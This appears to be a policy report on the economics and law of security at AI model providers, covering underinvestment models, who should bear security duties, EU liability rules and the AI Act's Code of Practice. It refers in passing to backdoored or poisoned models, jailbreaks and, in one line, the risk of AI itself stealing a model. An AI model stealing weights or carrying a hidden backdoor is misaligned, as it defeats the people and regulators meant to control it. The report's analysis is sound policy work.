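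Insurance could help if premiums fell as the provider's security improved, but insurers are already limiting their cover for AI. Managers may also be more cautious than this calculation implies. Gordon and Loeb leave catastrophic losses out of their model because a firm facing one would pay more than the loss multiplied by its probability to avoid the risk. A chief executive who would lose a career along with the company might well want to spend that much, while a shareholder with many other investments might not.

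### Dependence on other people's defences

A company's security also depends on the firms it is connected to. Attackers reached LiteLLM's users, for example, through a scanning tool that LiteLLM relied on. Kunreuther and Heal studied this problem in 2003 as "interdependent security". As Nagaraj and Lee summarise it, one party's weak protection raises the risk to the others, so the group invests less in security than would be best for it overall.

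Suppose that two companies exchange training data. Each has a 40% chance of a direct break-in this year unless it spends $3.5 million on protection. A company without protection also exposes its partner to a 30% chance of an intrusion through the shared connection, which the partner's own protection cannot stop. An intrusion by either route costs the victim $10 million, and a second one in the same year adds nothing. (The figures are invented.)

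If the partner has protection, buying it too saves a company an average of 40% of $10 million, or $4 million, which is more than the $3.5 million price. If the partner has none, the company may suffer the loss anyway, so protection saves it only 0.4 × 0.7 × $10 million, or $2.8 million. Each company therefore copies the other. They may both buy protection, or they may both go without and lose an average of $5.8 million each. An agreement could be enough to fix the problem, because neither company would want to drop its protection while the other kept its own.

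Nagaraj and Lee reach a more pessimistic conclusion in a model of connected financial institutions. Each institution i chooses a level of prevention between 0 and 1, and the cost rises with the square of that level. An intrusion can spread from one institution to another along links, and its strength falls by a factor t at each step. The level that is best for the institution itself and the level that is best for the whole group are

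own best level = (wλ₀/κ) × M_ii

group's best level = (wλ₀/κ) × z_i

The symbols are:

- w, the loss from an intrusion; λ₀, the basic rate of intrusions; and κ, which sets the cost of prevention.

- M_ii, which is 1 plus the discounted number of paths along which an intrusion that starts at institution i could come back to it.

- z_i, which is 1 plus the discounted number of paths from institution i to any institution, including itself.

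Each institution protects itself against trouble that might return to it but ignores the trouble it passes on. Suppose a supplier is linked to 20 banks, and an intrusion can spread from the supplier to the banks but not back. If t is 0.1, M_ii is 1 and z_i is 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3. The supplier should then choose three times as much prevention as it wants to, at nine times the cost. Nagaraj and Lee do not model providers of foundation models, but a provider with many dependent products and little exposure to them would resemble this supplier.

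In their simulation of 200 firms, a required minimum set at the level best for the group reduced expected harm by 39.1%. That figure depends on illustrative parameters, so it is a poor guide to real savings. The kind of agreement that would help the two companies above has no effect in their model. The model assumes that intrusions from different sources add up, so each institution's best choice is the same whatever its neighbours do. In the example of the two companies, the partner's choice matters because a second intrusion in the same year does no further harm. Real losses probably fall between these two cases, so talks among companies might achieve something, but relying on them would be risky.

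### Who pays for a safer model

Customers might pay higher fees for a better model, which could give the provider a reason to protect them even if no contract makes it share their losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how strongly such fees would motivate a provider. The paper is about safety rather than security. It covers everyday errors that more training makes rarer, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.

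Tsoy's model has one provider and at least two competing firms that use its base model. The example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots, one of which might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider bears no direct cost. The game has four steps:

1. The provider enters the market and decides how much to invest in safety.

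2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its fee for using the model.

3. Each firm decides how much to invest in additional safety training of its own.

4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and prices adjust until they sell everything.

Everyone maximises profit and knows what happened in the earlier steps, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last one. A firm's cost per unit of output, apart from fees, is

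c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data suits the firm's task less well than the firm's own. Accidents cost more when b is larger and decline faster with extra data when β is larger. Safety data cannot reduce the remaining cost, a. Each firm turns out to have a target level of safety, and it adds enough data to reach that level, or none if the provider has already reached it.

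The provider bargains with each firm, and the two split the gain from their deal. The provider's share, φ, depends on its bargaining power. Each pair takes the other firms' fees as given. If talks fail, the firm goes without AI while its rivals keep using it.

The provider may underinvest because it pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only a share of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider $6 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten agencies. Together, the agencies would gain $10 million, so they would be willing to pay for it. But if the provider gets half of each agency's gain, it earns only $5 million and does not make the improvement. The agencies cannot easily fix this through fees, because the provider has to invest before the bargaining begins and each agency negotiates only for itself.

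Under Tsoy's formulas, when firms pay by subscription and still add some safety data of their own, the provider collects φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times as much as would maximise the industry's profit. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, that is only a quarter. Charging by the token reduces the provider's investment further, because higher costs per unit lead firms to use the model less.

The competing firms, by contrast, invest more in security than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The agency will spend money to win that business, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch firms. If competition is strong enough, the firms also invest more than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' gains from buying the product. By Tsoy's condition, this happens with eight or more firms when products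 are moderately similar (γ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1).

This does not mean that the products are too safe, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers from accidents. When an appendix includes that harm, the best level of investment may be higher. It may also be lower, because a safer and cheaper product sells more, which creates more occasions for accidents that training cannot prevent. More competitors do not always lead to more safety, since competition also reduces the profits that pay for it.

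Competition can also reduce or eliminate the provider's shortfall. Each firm is willing to pay for an improvement as if it would gain an edge, although its rivals get the same model. This is why Tsoy concludes only that the provider *may* underinvest.

Minimum standards raise investment in this model. If the rule applies to the provider, the firms may do less, but total safety doesn't fall. If it applies to the finished products, the firms do whatever is still needed to reach the minimum, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A moderate minimum for the provider can even raise the industry's profit, because the provider can do once what each firm would otherwise do separately. A very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and does not find that weak rules backfire, as Laufer and colleagues did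 in an earlier model.

In these results, the provider's underinvestment does not make the firms' products less safe as long as the firms still add safety data, because they make up the difference at greater expense. But a downstream developer can't make up for weak security on the provider's servers or weights, and the evidence on jailbreaks suggests that careful prompts do little to prevent them. Underinvestment in security would therefore probably lead to more breaches as well as higher costs.

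Tsoy also assumes that the firms know how safe the model is when they bargain. If they could not tell, they would not pay more for a safer one, and the provider's incentive from fees would disappear. Because of this assumption, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees in Tsoy's model. In the worked model, where fees don't respond to security, the same move raises spending from $4.1 million to $21.6 million. Real customers probably know something about a provider's security but much less than the provider does, so the real effect is likely to be between these two cases.

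### Why the gap may be smaller

A provider that is breached can lose more than the cost of repairs. Brundage accepts that a major incident could destroy a company's reputation and slow it down far more than security measures would. Business customers have already reacted strongly to one breach in the AI industry, when Meta suspended its work with Mercor after Mercor's data was stolen. But Mercor's customers were a few very large companies that knew about the breach. A clinic that uses a model through two intermediaries is in a much weaker position to react.

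Large customers can also negotiate for compensation. In the worked model, contracts that cover $800 million of these customers' losses achieve most of the possible improvement. The contracts would have to commit the provider to paying, because one that only mentions security adds little to what the provider expects to lose. They also don't cover people who never signed one, such as the patients of a hospital that uses the foundation model.

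A provider has a strong reason to protect its weights, because their theft could give away its lead. If losing that lead would cost it another $1,000 million, it would count $1,200 million in total losses and spend $24.6 million on security. This motive is much weaker for jailbreaks or poisoned training data. The loss from theft also depends on whether the thief becomes a competitor. A criminal who used the weights only to develop jailbreaks might do little harm to the provider but a great deal to its customers.

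Customers can reduce the damage by limiting what the AI can do. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it. When breaches are expensive and the firm's controls are weak, it may respond to a more capable model by using AI less, because that model would need wider access to data and systems. Such caution would bring other people's losses below $1,800 million, but there is little sign of it yet. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed.

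Companies might even spend too much on defence if better defences only send attackers elsewhere. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) considers attackers who pick the target with the highest expected value. When one company improves its defences, some attackers move on to others, so the company gains more than society does. If every company does this, they may all overspend to avoid being the next target. Bono argues for this from a model with one attacker and one defender, but does not derive it in a model with several defenders.

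In the worked model, if half of the breaches a provider prevents happen at another provider instead, with the same total damage, the budget that is best for everyone falls from $34.7 million to $21.6 million. The provider's own budget of $4.1 million would be too much only if more than 90% of the breaches moved. Some diversion is likely when attackers want to steal model weights, because leading models are often close substitutes. It is less likely when they want to reach a particular bank through the model it uses. A rule that improved every provider's defences would also leave attackers with fewer easy alternatives.

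Bono expects companies to spend too little on sharing what they learn about attacks, because a company that reports an attack helps everyone else recognise the next one but gets only a small part of the benefit. Such sharing would help less against a compromised base model than against most other attacks. Bono notes that when attackers compromise a supplier, the damage reaches its customers automatically, and shared warnings can only help detect what the attackers do next.

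### The size of the gap

None of these economic models uses data on what providers spend on security, so they are better evidence that a gap is likely than of its size. The losses that a budget should depend on are also hard to measure. In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) write that nobody knows accurately how many data breaches happened last year, because organisations define breaches differently, report them inconsistently and fail to notice many of them. They conclude that it is impossible to say how much to spend on preventing future breaches.

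Dykstra and Yurcik argue that markets systematically provide too little security because those who pay for it don't receive all the benefits. They want a national system for collecting data and coordinating responses. Their economic argument draws on Anderson and Varian, so it adds little independent evidence about AI providers.

Knowing how the costs of a typical breach divide between the provider and everyone else would be more useful for judging underinvestment than counting breaches or reading the provider's accounts. In the worked model, the best budget for everyone is $10 million if other people lose as much as the provider, and $34.7 million if they lose nine times as much. Frequent breaches would not prove underinvestment, since even the best budget in the model leaves a 2.2% chance of a breach every year. A provider's accounts would not settle the matter, because American banks had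 less fraud than European ones on smaller budgets.

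## Should security duties fall on the provider, the product maker or both?

If providers spend too little on security, a government could require them to do more. It could also put the duty on product makers, the downstream developers that sell finished tools to hospitals, banks and other users. A common principle assigns a duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) found similar logic in the proposals for the EU's AI Act. For example, developers had to manage risks that arose during development, while professional users had to follow the instructions.

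A base model's provider should clearly have the duty to screen its training data for planted material. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thousand product makers use the model and that screening would cost the provider $5 million. If each product maker instead spent $50,000 testing the finished model for backdoors, they would spend $50 million in total and probably find less, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. But the provider cannot know which files a clinic's assistant needs to open, whereas the firm that built the assistant can restrict its access in an afternoon.

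| Weakness | Who can prevent it most cheaply | What the other party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Provider | Limit what a triggered backdoor could reach |
| Stolen weights | Provider | Almost nothing |
| Excessive permissions | Product maker | Offer cautious default settings |
| Leaked credentials, such as access keys | Product maker | Issue keys that expire quickly |
| Hostile inputs | Both | Not applicable |

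Who should bear a security duty can depend on the facts. A firm that fine-tunes a model can most easily keep poisoned data out of its own fine-tuning set. A provider is responsible for credentials that its own staff or suppliers hold, such as the key to Mythos Preview that contractors obtained.

The provider and the product maker should share the duty to defend against hostile inputs because each can do something the other cannot. If a provider trains its model to resist jailbreaks, every product built on that model benefits, and the prompts and simple filters that a small firm can afford are a poor substitute for that training. But only the product maker can decide whether an assistant that reads emails from strangers may also send money.

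Laufer, an AI researcher, thinks the search for one best-placed company overlooks how a rule for one company changes what the others do. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, he imagines a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers could then relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will catch any problems.

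### How a weak standard can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, worked this idea out as a game between one provider and one product maker. It is about safety, not security, and the simplest version measures a product's safety with a single number. The game has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the provider, the product maker, both or neither.

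2. The firms agree how to split the revenue. The provider gets a share δ and the product maker gets the rest.

3. The provider builds a model with safety level β₀.

4. The product maker raises the level to β₁, or leaves it unchanged.

5. The product earns r × β₁, so a safer product brings in more money.

Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both get nothing. Their profits are

provider's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

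product maker's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Each firm's cost is proportional to the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

The product maker moves last, so the analysis starts with its choice. At the margin, each unit of safety it adds earns it (1 − δ)r and costs it 2c₁(β₁ − β₀). It adds safety until the two are equal, raising the level it received by (1 − δ)r/(2c₁). The provider anticipates this and chooses β₀ = δr/(2c₀). If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally (δ = 0.5), the provider reaches 0.25 and the product maker adds another 0.25. The final level is 0.5, and each firm's profit is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

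Now suppose that the regulator requires the product maker to reach 0.49, which is below the product's current level, and asks nothing of the provider. The provider can then invest nothing and leave the product maker to reach 0.49 alone. Doing so costs the product maker 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so it still makes a small profit. The provider also earns 0.245, at no cost, which is more than its previous 0.1875. The final level falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

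An even weaker rule can reduce safety more. With the same figures, if the product maker's minimum is above 0.375, the provider earns more by investing nothing, because half of that minimum is more than the 0.1875 the provider earned before. A minimum just above 0.375 cuts final safety by about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 raises safety.

These calculations keep the revenue split fixed, but renegotiating it would not necessarily solve the problem. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the firms learn of the 0.49 rule and then choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The provider takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, the product maker earns nothing, and the final level is still 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also prove that for any fixed split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the product maker will backfire. In a later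 version, they show that this also happens when firms invest in performance as well as safety, provided that both would have invested in each without a rule.

### Standards for both firms

The table compares several rules in the same example, with revenue split equally. The values in the rows with a minimum of 0.49 or 1 for the product maker alone, and in the row for the provider alone, come from applying the paper's formulas.

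| Minimum required | Provider's level | Final level | Provider's profit | Product maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for product maker | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for product maker | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for provider, 1 for product maker | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule on the product maker alone raises safety, but the provider takes all the profit. Rules on both firms double the original level of safety and increase each firm's profit by a third.

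The law makes the firms better off because it makes the product maker's promise credible. Without it, they could agree that the provider will reach 0.5 and the product maker will then reach 1. But once the provider had spent the money to reach 0.5, the product maker would do better to stop at 0.75, where it would earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The provider would be left with 0.125, less than it earned before the agreement. Since the provider can foresee this, it does not invest the extra money.

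Laufer and colleagues illustrate the same point with an example of one provider and three product makers in different fields, all investing in both performance and safety. When only the product makers must meet a minimum safety level of 1.2, safety falls in two of the three fields and in total. When the provider must also meet a minimum of 0.8, the products become safer than they would be without any rules, with no loss of performance.

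The level of each security minimum matters, as well as which firm has to meet it. In the simpler game, minimums of 0.8 and 1.2 would stop the product from being made, because the provider would spend 0.64 to earn 0.6. Rules on both firms can also backfire if the provider's minimum is too low. A rule on the provider alone never backfires in this model, so it is the safer choice for a regulator that does not know the firms' costs.

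In the game, both firms' work counts towards the same total, so the product maker can make up for anything the provider leaves out. In practice, a product maker can partly make up for a model's weakness against hostile inputs by adding filters around it, but it can't make up for stolen weights or poisoned training data. The case for making providers responsible for preventing theft and poisoning therefore doesn't depend on the backfiring effect.

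### Why Tsoy's model gives a different answer

By contrast, Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for finished products never reduces total safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and fee bargaining.

The first is how product makers respond to a less safe base model. In the game above, without a rule, they add the same amount of safety however safe the base model is, so a provider that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A rule that forces product makers to fill the gap lets the provider do less without that loss. In Tsoy's model, product makers reach their target level of safety even without a rule. A minimum below that target changes nothing, because the provider could already rely on them to fill the gap.

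The second difference is how the provider gets paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix their revenue shares before the provider invests. Once the product maker is doing just enough to meet the minimum, any further work by the provider saves the product maker money but earns the provider nothing. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate fees after the provider has invested, and the provider gets part of what it has saved the product makers. A strict standard creates more work for the product makers, so the provider can earn more by doing some of it for them.

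Neither paper tests its assumptions on data. Researchers could compare products built on more and less secure base models. If makers using less secure models add enough filters and testing to reach about the same level of security, Tsoy's model is probably closer to the truth. If makers add about the same protection whatever the base model, the backfiring result becomes more plausible. Data on whether providers can charge more for a more secure model would also help.

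The best evidence would come from a new rule that applied only to product makers. Researchers could run the same attacks on base models before and after the rule took effect, and see whether the models had become easier to attack. But a provider that sells one model worldwide might not respond to a rule in a single country, and its security might change for other reasons. In the meantime, it would be sensible to avoid weak rules that apply only to product makers. This is because rules on providers raise safety in both models, as long as they are not so strict that the provider leaves the market.

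### Firms that modify a model

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, consider what to do about firms that fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. Their main concern is that such firms could make a model more dangerous to third parties, for example by removing its refusal to help with chemical weapons. But fine-tuning can also make a product easier to attack, so much of their reasoning applies to security. They compare three approaches:

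- Regulate the firms that modify models. A regulator could then act directly against a firm that had removed a safeguard. But there are a great many such firms, and compliance is hardest for the small ones. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, went from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

- Require providers to reduce the risks from later changes. They could check who their customers are, monitor fine-tuning or forbid certain changes. Many providers already do some of this. But they cannot foresee every change, and they might forbid useful ones or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they were complying. A provider might also evade a ban on certain fine-tuning by having a subsidiary do it.

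- Issue voluntary guidance, or clarify how existing law on negligence applies. This is quick and cheap, and governments can test an idea before making it compulsory, but firms can ignore guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now and security duties for providers whenever governments regulate them. They would not add rules for firms that modify models unless harm continues. This order fits the result that rules on providers alone do not backfire.

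If direct rules become necessary, Williams and colleagues suggest limiting them to firms that modify an already regulated model. The rules would cover a firm that had knowingly and significantly weakened the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe its changes could create unacceptable risks. The firm would have to register with a regulator and show either that its changes had not created such risks or that it had dealt with them.

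This test is well designed to catch people who remove safeguards on purpose, but it may miss those who do so by accident. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can badly weaken a model's refusals. A firm that did not test its model afterwards would have no reason to suspect a problem, so it might escape the rule through carelessness. A simple duty to repeat a standard set of tests after fine-tuning would probably catch more of these cases. The provider could supply the tests, which would keep the cost low for small firms.

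### The objection from open-weight developers

A provider can meet some of these duties only if it still controls its model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers of open-weight models cannot recall existing copies or, by default, see how people use them. A law that required every provider to monitor use or withdraw a faulty model would therefore effectively ban publishing weights.

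Some of the people who wrote the paper worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models. But Williams and colleagues, who favour rules for providers, also accept that many of the duties they propose would be impractical for open models.

A ban on open models would also weaken security in some ways. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models reduce monoculture because firms can customise them more easily. They compare dependence on one base model to the widespread use of Intel and ARM-based chips, which allowed the Meltdown and Spectre flaws to affect so many computers. The jailbreak experiments suggest that customisation helps less than this implies, but a ban would also remove the protection that open models give against outages and bad updates.

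One reply to the objection is that the most important duties come before release. Any provider can screen its training data, look for backdoors and publish a digital fingerprint that lets people check whether someone has altered the file they downloaded. None of this requires control over later copies. Because nobody can recall the weights, any mistake will stay in circulation, which is a reason to test them more carefully.

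Other companies could take on some of the later duties. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosting companies know which models their customers run, so developers could work with them on monitoring. Sites that distribute weights can stop further downloads of a faulty version, and could perhaps warn people who already have it. These measures would not reach someone who runs a model privately. However, a firm that has the weights can often do more for itself. Williams and colleagues note that such a firm may be better able to find and fix problems caused by its own changes than one that fine-tunes a hosted model.

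Which party can prevent security failures most cheaply therefore depends on how the provider releases the model. If the model is hosted, the provider should monitor and repair it. If it is open-weight, those duties belong mostly to whoever runs it, but the provider should still have to test the model before release and publish warnings about flaws found later.

### Standards or liability

A government could also let people sue after a breach instead of telling companies in advance what to do. Kretschmer and colleagues favour making liability the main way to regulate AI. They criticise the draft AI Act for requiring training data to be "free of errors and complete", which they consider incompatible with basic statistics. They argue that liability would encourage companies to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it if something goes wrong.

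Their criticism is a useful warning for anyone writing security rules. No provider could guarantee that its training data is free of poisoned documents, so a standard should instead require reasonable measures, such as recording where data came from and testing the finished model.

Liability does not require anyone to predict the next kind of attack, and it imposes costs only for harm that has happened. But it has four weaknesses when many products share a base model.

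The first difficulty is proving what caused the harm. If a bank's chatbot gives away a customer's savings, the fault could lie in the base model, the fine-tuning or the permissions that the bank's supplier chose, and the companies hold most of the evidence. If a thief had used stolen model weights to develop the attack, the customer might never learn of the theft. Williams and colleagues mention that lawmakers could presume a developer responsible in some cases, which would shift the burden of proof to the developer.

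Some firms could not pay for the harm they caused, which weakens their reason to prevent it. This is probably a bigger problem with small product makers than with the largest providers. A minimum security standard would require these firms to spend money on prevention anyway, though somebody would have to check that they complied.

Contracts can also shift the cost of a security failure. A provider's terms might require product makers to cover any claims against it, in which case the threat of lawsuits would give the provider little reason to improve its security. Large customers may be able to refuse such terms, but small start-ups usually can't.

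The last weakness is that courts develop the law slowly. The first major case about a shared flaw might come only after a thousand products had failed together. Standards can be slow too, and they go out of date, but they can apply before the first disaster.

Standards and liability can support each other. A standard could require companies to keep records that would help victims prove what went wrong, and courts could use official guidance to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. For poisoned data and stolen weights, however, a minimum standard for providers looks more important than liability, because victims would struggle especially to prove what caused the harm.

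### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to make such lawsuits easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet.

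The directive also covers component makers. If a defective component makes a product defective, the victim can claim against both the component maker and the manufacturer that built it into the product. A base model inside a medical assistant would probably count as a component, so an injured patient could sue the model provider as well as the product maker. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer. This could apply to some firms that fine-tune models, although courts will have to decide how much fine-tuning counts as substantial.

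Several of its rules address the weaknesses of ordinary liability. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. A company cannot escape liability to the victim through a contract, or just because a hacker exploited the defect. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. This test is stricter for a hosted model than for one whose weights are on other people's computers.

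Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable. It is unclear how far this exemption would protect a large company that publishes weights for free and profits from them in other ways.

The directive's biggest limitation for base-model security is that it covers only some kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. A patient hurt by a corrupted medical record may have a claim. The directive excludes purely financial losses, so a bank customer whose savings disappear probably cannot claim, and neither can a company that loses a week's sales when its provider goes offline. Protection against those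 losses would still depend on contracts, other national laws and whatever security standards providers have to meet.

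## What does the law already require of model providers?

Compensation comes after a security failure, but several laws now try to prevent such failures. Some require a provider to reach a certain level of protection. Others require it to publish a security plan and follow it, but let it choose the level. If providers have little incentive to spend on security, the level they choose may fall well short of what their customers need.

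### The EU's duty to protect the most advanced models

The EU AI Act calls base models "general-purpose AI models". Every provider that offers one in the EU must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act requires cybersecurity only for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

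Providers must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, which reproduces the law. The Act does not define "adequate", but its preamble gives some guidance. The passage on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists accidental leaks, theft, unauthorised access and ways around a model's safeguards as threats to consider, and weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as things to secure. Courts use the preamble to interpret the law, but it creates no duties of its own.

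A company outside the EU has the same duties if it puts its model on the EU market, according to the current text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has none of these duties, because it becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing used to train the original model, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

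### What "adequate" means in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, expands that one line into a list of measures. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Under the Code, each provider must name the attackers that its defences are meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing (the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page has the full text). The Code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with attack infrastructure already in place but no access to the target. Defending against these attackers is close to RAND's SL3, the security level that should stop criminal syndicates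 and insiders. The Code does not expressly require any provider to withstand state hackers, though providers must consider "other expected threat actors".

The Code then lists measures against these attackers. A provider can replace most of them with others that achieve the same aim. They include:

- an internal register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device

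- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit

- a review at least every six months of which people and programs may use the weights

- background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change them

- checks of the training data for signs of tampering

- outside security reviews, where the provider's own expertise is inadequate.

This is a real minimum standard, and much more specific than the Act. But it is designed mainly to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them, and it fits the problem of shared dependence less well. The Code requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include the simultaneous failure of a thousand products. Signatories must also look for other risks, including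 risks to critical sectors, and should consider the number of business users among other factors.

Under the Code, the required level of security also depends on what the model can do, but not on how many products rely on it. Nagaraj and Lee's analysis implies that this number should affect the requirement. In the earlier example of a model with a thousand dependents, a break-in had to cost about $40 million to deter a criminal, far more than the €1 million operation the Code describes.

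The biggest gap is that the Code exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model, but much less sense for tampering. If an intruder altered an older hosted model, its customers would suffer just as much whether or not somebody had published a better one. The exemption also covers more models each time open-weight models improve. Article 55 still requires "adequate" protection for exempt models with systemic risk, but without the Code's list it is hard to know what "adequate" means.

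The Code only partly covers poisoned data. It puts its check for tampering under insider threats, and elsewhere mentions cleaning training data only as an example of a safety measure. A provider could comply with both provisions and still miss 250 poisoned documents among billions of web pages. The security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, but not outages.

Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. They have two days if a model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. They have ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to health or property. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. The reports go to regulators,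 and the Code does not list customers among the recipients.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The security duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), delayed other parts of the Act. When the delay was a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found that it would not directly affect these powers over model providers.

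A further regulation sets out how inspections work (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The Commission can ask for a model's weights and for access to the servers that host it. It can also tell the provider to switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures based on initial evidence of a violation. Before any fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

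A fine of 3% of turnover could considerably increase a provider's security budget. If the provider in the worked model of security spending had a turnover of $10 billion and received the maximum fine for every breach, each breach would cost it another $300 million, and it would roughly triple its extra spending, to $12.4 million. The real effect would be smaller, because a provider can suffer a breach without having broken the law, and some breaches stay hidden.

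Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) says that more than 30 companies got requests about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security, so most of the companies probably got no questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the main concern was how these developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model.

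The Commission increased its pressure on the leading companies in the autumn. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later the Commission demanded answers about model risks from OpenAI and Anthropic (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). These publicly known steps did not include fines.

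Recalling a widely used model would be awkward. Withdrawing a hosted model would cut off every customer at once, as the American order on Fable 5 did, and recalling an open-weight model would leave existing copies in use. Orders to fix a particular weakness are therefore likely to be more useful, but they require inspectors who can find it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led work on the Code's security chapter had called for 100.

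Downstream developers can help detect inadequate cybersecurity at model providers. They now have a channel for complaining to the AI Office when they suspect it, as 高 reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). But a developer who sees only a model's answers is unlikely to notice that its weights are poorly protected.

### Security rules for finished products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting and give a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements start on 11 December 2027, when makers must design products without known exploitable weaknesses and supply security updates. National authorities can fine makers that break the rules up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

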